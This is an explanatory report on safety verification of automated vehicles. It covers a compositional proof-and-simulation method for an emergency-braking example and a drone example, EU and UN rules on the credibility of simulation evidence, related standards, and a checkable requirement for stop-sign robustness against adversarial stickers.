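The main example is an emergency braking system that must keep a car more than 5 metres behind the car ahead, at speeds of up to 5.4 metres per second (12 mph). A radar, a laser sensor and a camera each estimate the distance, and the software uses the median. The radar's supplier guarantees an error of at most 0.1 metres if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide. The laser's supplier guarantees the same in air free of rain and snow, and the camera has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, two of the three estimates are within 0.1 metres of the truth, so the median is too, however wrong the camera is. Both apply in 35% of the scenes, so the tool can spend all its simulation time on the other 65%.

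The rest of the argument needs no simulation. A Lean proof shows that the software always brakes fully when the estimated distance is too short. Vin and colleagues assume that full braking slows the car as expected with a probability of at least 99%, at 99.9% confidence, which a separate brake test might show. To combine the parts, the tool adds their maximum failure probabilities and multiplies their confidence levels. If the distance estimate is accurate in at least 92.55% of scenes, also at 99.9% confidence, the car keeps its distance in at least 91.55% of scenes, with a confidence of 0.999 · 0.999, or 99.8%.

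| Eight hours of simulation | Testing all scenes | Testing only scenes without guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Valid simulated runs | 3,594 | 3,643 |
| Scenes counted as passes without simulation | 0 | 1,876 |
| Runs with an inaccurate distance | 220 | 197 |
| Lower bound, distance accurate | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Lower bound, car keeps its distance | 91.55% | 94.59% |

Vin and colleagues report that the combined analysis gave a better bound after 15 minutes than testing all scenes gave after eight hours. Their counts give some reason to doubt this comparison. Both analyses estimate the share of scenes in which the distance stays accurate, so with thousands of runs they should nearly agree. But the failure rate was 6.1% when they tested all scenes and 3.6% in the combined analysis, a difference far too large for chance. This disagreement accounts for about 2.5 of the 3 percentage points of improvement,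 and the smaller margin of error that the method is meant to provide accounts for only 0.5. One possible explanation is that the simulated radar or laser sometimes erred in conditions where they assume it is accurate, which would have made the combined analysis count some failures as passes.

A second example, a drone flying along a wall in wind, is a cleaner test of the method. The sensors' and motors' rated conditions hold in 53% of the scenes, and no run failed in either analysis. In eight hours, testing all scenes gave a lower bound of 99.61% on the probability of success from 1,752 runs. The combined analysis gave a bound of 99.81% in the same time, halving the upper limit on the failure probability. Both bounds are at 99.9% confidence. Vin and colleagues spent a long time writing the braking proofs by hand, but Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes.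 Lean checks each proof, so a mistake by the agent cannot go undetected as long as the contracts are specified correctly.

The braking example modeled the camera as the true distance plus a little random noise, so it did not test a perception network. The bounds also apply only to the simulated system, and Vin and colleagues leave the sim-to-real gap to future work. A tester could still use the method for the stop sign. If a map supplier guarantees the positions of permanent signs, the simulation budget can go to temporary signs that the map may not list. But a wrong guarantee would make the whole bound wrong, so the tester should also simulate some of the scenes the guarantee covers and check that they pass.

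### What regulators accept

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, allows simulation as evidence, but approval tests "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The approval authority must also carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, such as avoiding a pedestrian who crosses the lane, that fit the vehicle's operational design domain.

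The regulation also sets out how a manufacturer must show that a simulator is credible. The manufacturer has to submit a "simulation handbook" that covers, among other things:

- the simulator's purpose, assumptions and known limitations
- a comparison with real measurements, such as detection rates or the moment of braking, and a justification of the difference it tolerates
- the parameters that affect the results most
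- the uncertainty in the results, with safety margins to match
- the exact simulator version behind each result, and a way to rerun random models identically

Suppose that in 20 paired approaches the network detects the simulated stop sign up to 5 metres earlier than the real one. The manufacturer could then add 5 metres to the 25.8-metre stopping distance and count any simulated detection closer than 30.8 metres as a failure. The simulator must also perform the same way outside these validation scenarios, which is much harder to establish because a finite set of comparisons can make it plausible but cannot prove it.

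The regulation's definitions fit the natural part of the stop-sign search well. They list missed detections, fog, shadows and sunlight as sources of risk, and a low sun that blinds the camera as a critical scenario. Neither the definitions nor the credibility rules mention adversarial artefacts or falsification. The closest requirement to falsification is to explore the simulator's input parameters widely enough to find combinations that make the simulator itself unstable or unrealistic. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for automated valet parking and left the credibility rules unchanged.

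A search that finds no failures also cannot show by itself that a vehicle meets the regulation's standard for acceptable risk. Under the regulation, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A manufacturer needs a rate to make that comparison, and a search for failures does not produce one.

The United Nations' vehicle forum adopted similar rules for a larger group of countries on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The part meant for type approval, draft UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. Under a United Nations notice (2026), countries have six months to object, a period that runs into 2027.

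The UN rules rely more on the manufacturer's audited safety management system, safety case and monitoring after launch than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria, UN News (2026) reports. A June 2026 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. UN working groups are also discussing whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other vehicle rules. They have not yet settled the credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

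Falsification fits naturally into ISO 21448, although the standard uses other terms. As Betschinske and colleagues describe it, a manufacturer must look for "triggering conditions", circumstances that expose a weakness in the system. A counterexample is one such condition. The manufacturer must then evaluate known hazardous scenarios and show that the risk from unknown ones is acceptable. A simulated search helps mainly with evaluating the known scenarios. For unknown scenarios, the recommended methods include long-term fleet tests and exploration of real roads, because a search can only test scenes within the space the tester defined.

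Four other documents affect how a company presents its results. ISO 34502 provides a framework for scenario-based safety evaluation, and ISO 34505 covers evaluating scenarios and deriving test cases from them. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles, and UL 4600 covers the safety case for an autonomous product. A company that cites any of them still has to state the premises in the first table, because a falsification result depends on those premises.

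### A requirement that a tester can check

The requirement "The perception system shall be robust to adversarial signs" does not define robustness, set limits on the attacker, or specify any test. A manufacturer could therefore claim to meet it after testing one printed sticker in sunshine, and a critic could claim a violation after painting over the whole sign.

The version below is verifiable. Its figures are illustrative, and a company would have to justify its own.

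| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Scenes | Straight, dry road; approach at 30 mph; fog from 0 to 60 on CARLA's scale; sun from 0 to 40 degrees; a branch over at most half the sign; new, faded or defaced paint |
| Attacker | One flat sticker of at most 20 × 20 cm anywhere on the sign, in colours measured from a print; the attacker knows the network's weights but does not choose the weather |
| Property | The bumper never crosses the line, and the car stands still within 3 metres of it before the run's time limit |
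| Search without stickers | 2,000 independent random runs, then 669 runs of active search |
| Search with stickers | 48 hours of gradient-based optimisation, then 459 new random runs with each of the five most harmful designs |
| Search check | The active search finds at least 18 of 20 planted faults, each covering 0.1% of the space; the sticker optimisation defeats an older network known to be vulnerable |
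| Simulator check | In 20 recorded approaches, five of them in fog, the network detects the simulated sign at most 5 metres earlier than the real one |
| Acceptance | No run violates the property, and in every run the network detects the sign at least 30.8 metres away |
| Repeat the test | After any change to the network, tracker, planner, brakes, camera or simulator; when a stronger sticker attack appears; before the car drives faster or on wet roads |

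The zero-failure formula shows that if a sticker has no failures in 459 runs, its failure rate is below 1% at 99% confidence. The chance of error for five stickers adds up to at most 5%, so all five limits hold together at 95% confidence. The optimisation has to choose the stickers on separate runs, because using the same runs to choose and test them would bias the result.

At 30 seconds each, the random, active and sticker runs take about 41 hours on one machine. The planted-fault trials take up to 112 hours more, though each can stop as soon as the search finds its fault. The tester has to repeat these trials only when the search method or semantic space changes, but has to repeat the other runs for every new software version.

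A rule that allows no failures will reject some good systems. A car that fails in 0.05% of approaches has only a 37% chance of passing 2,000 random runs. If that is too strict, the company can allow one failure and accept a higher bound of 0.24% on the failure rate. It has to decide this before the first run, and the report must include any failed attempt.

If the system passes, the manufacturer can state that this version fails in fewer than 0.15% of the simulated approaches without a sticker, and in fewer than 1% with any of the five stickers tested. Both bounds hold at 95% confidence for the weather conditions in the scenario program. An untested sticker could still cause more failures, so the manufacturer also has to report the limits placed on the attacker and the 48 hours of optimisation.
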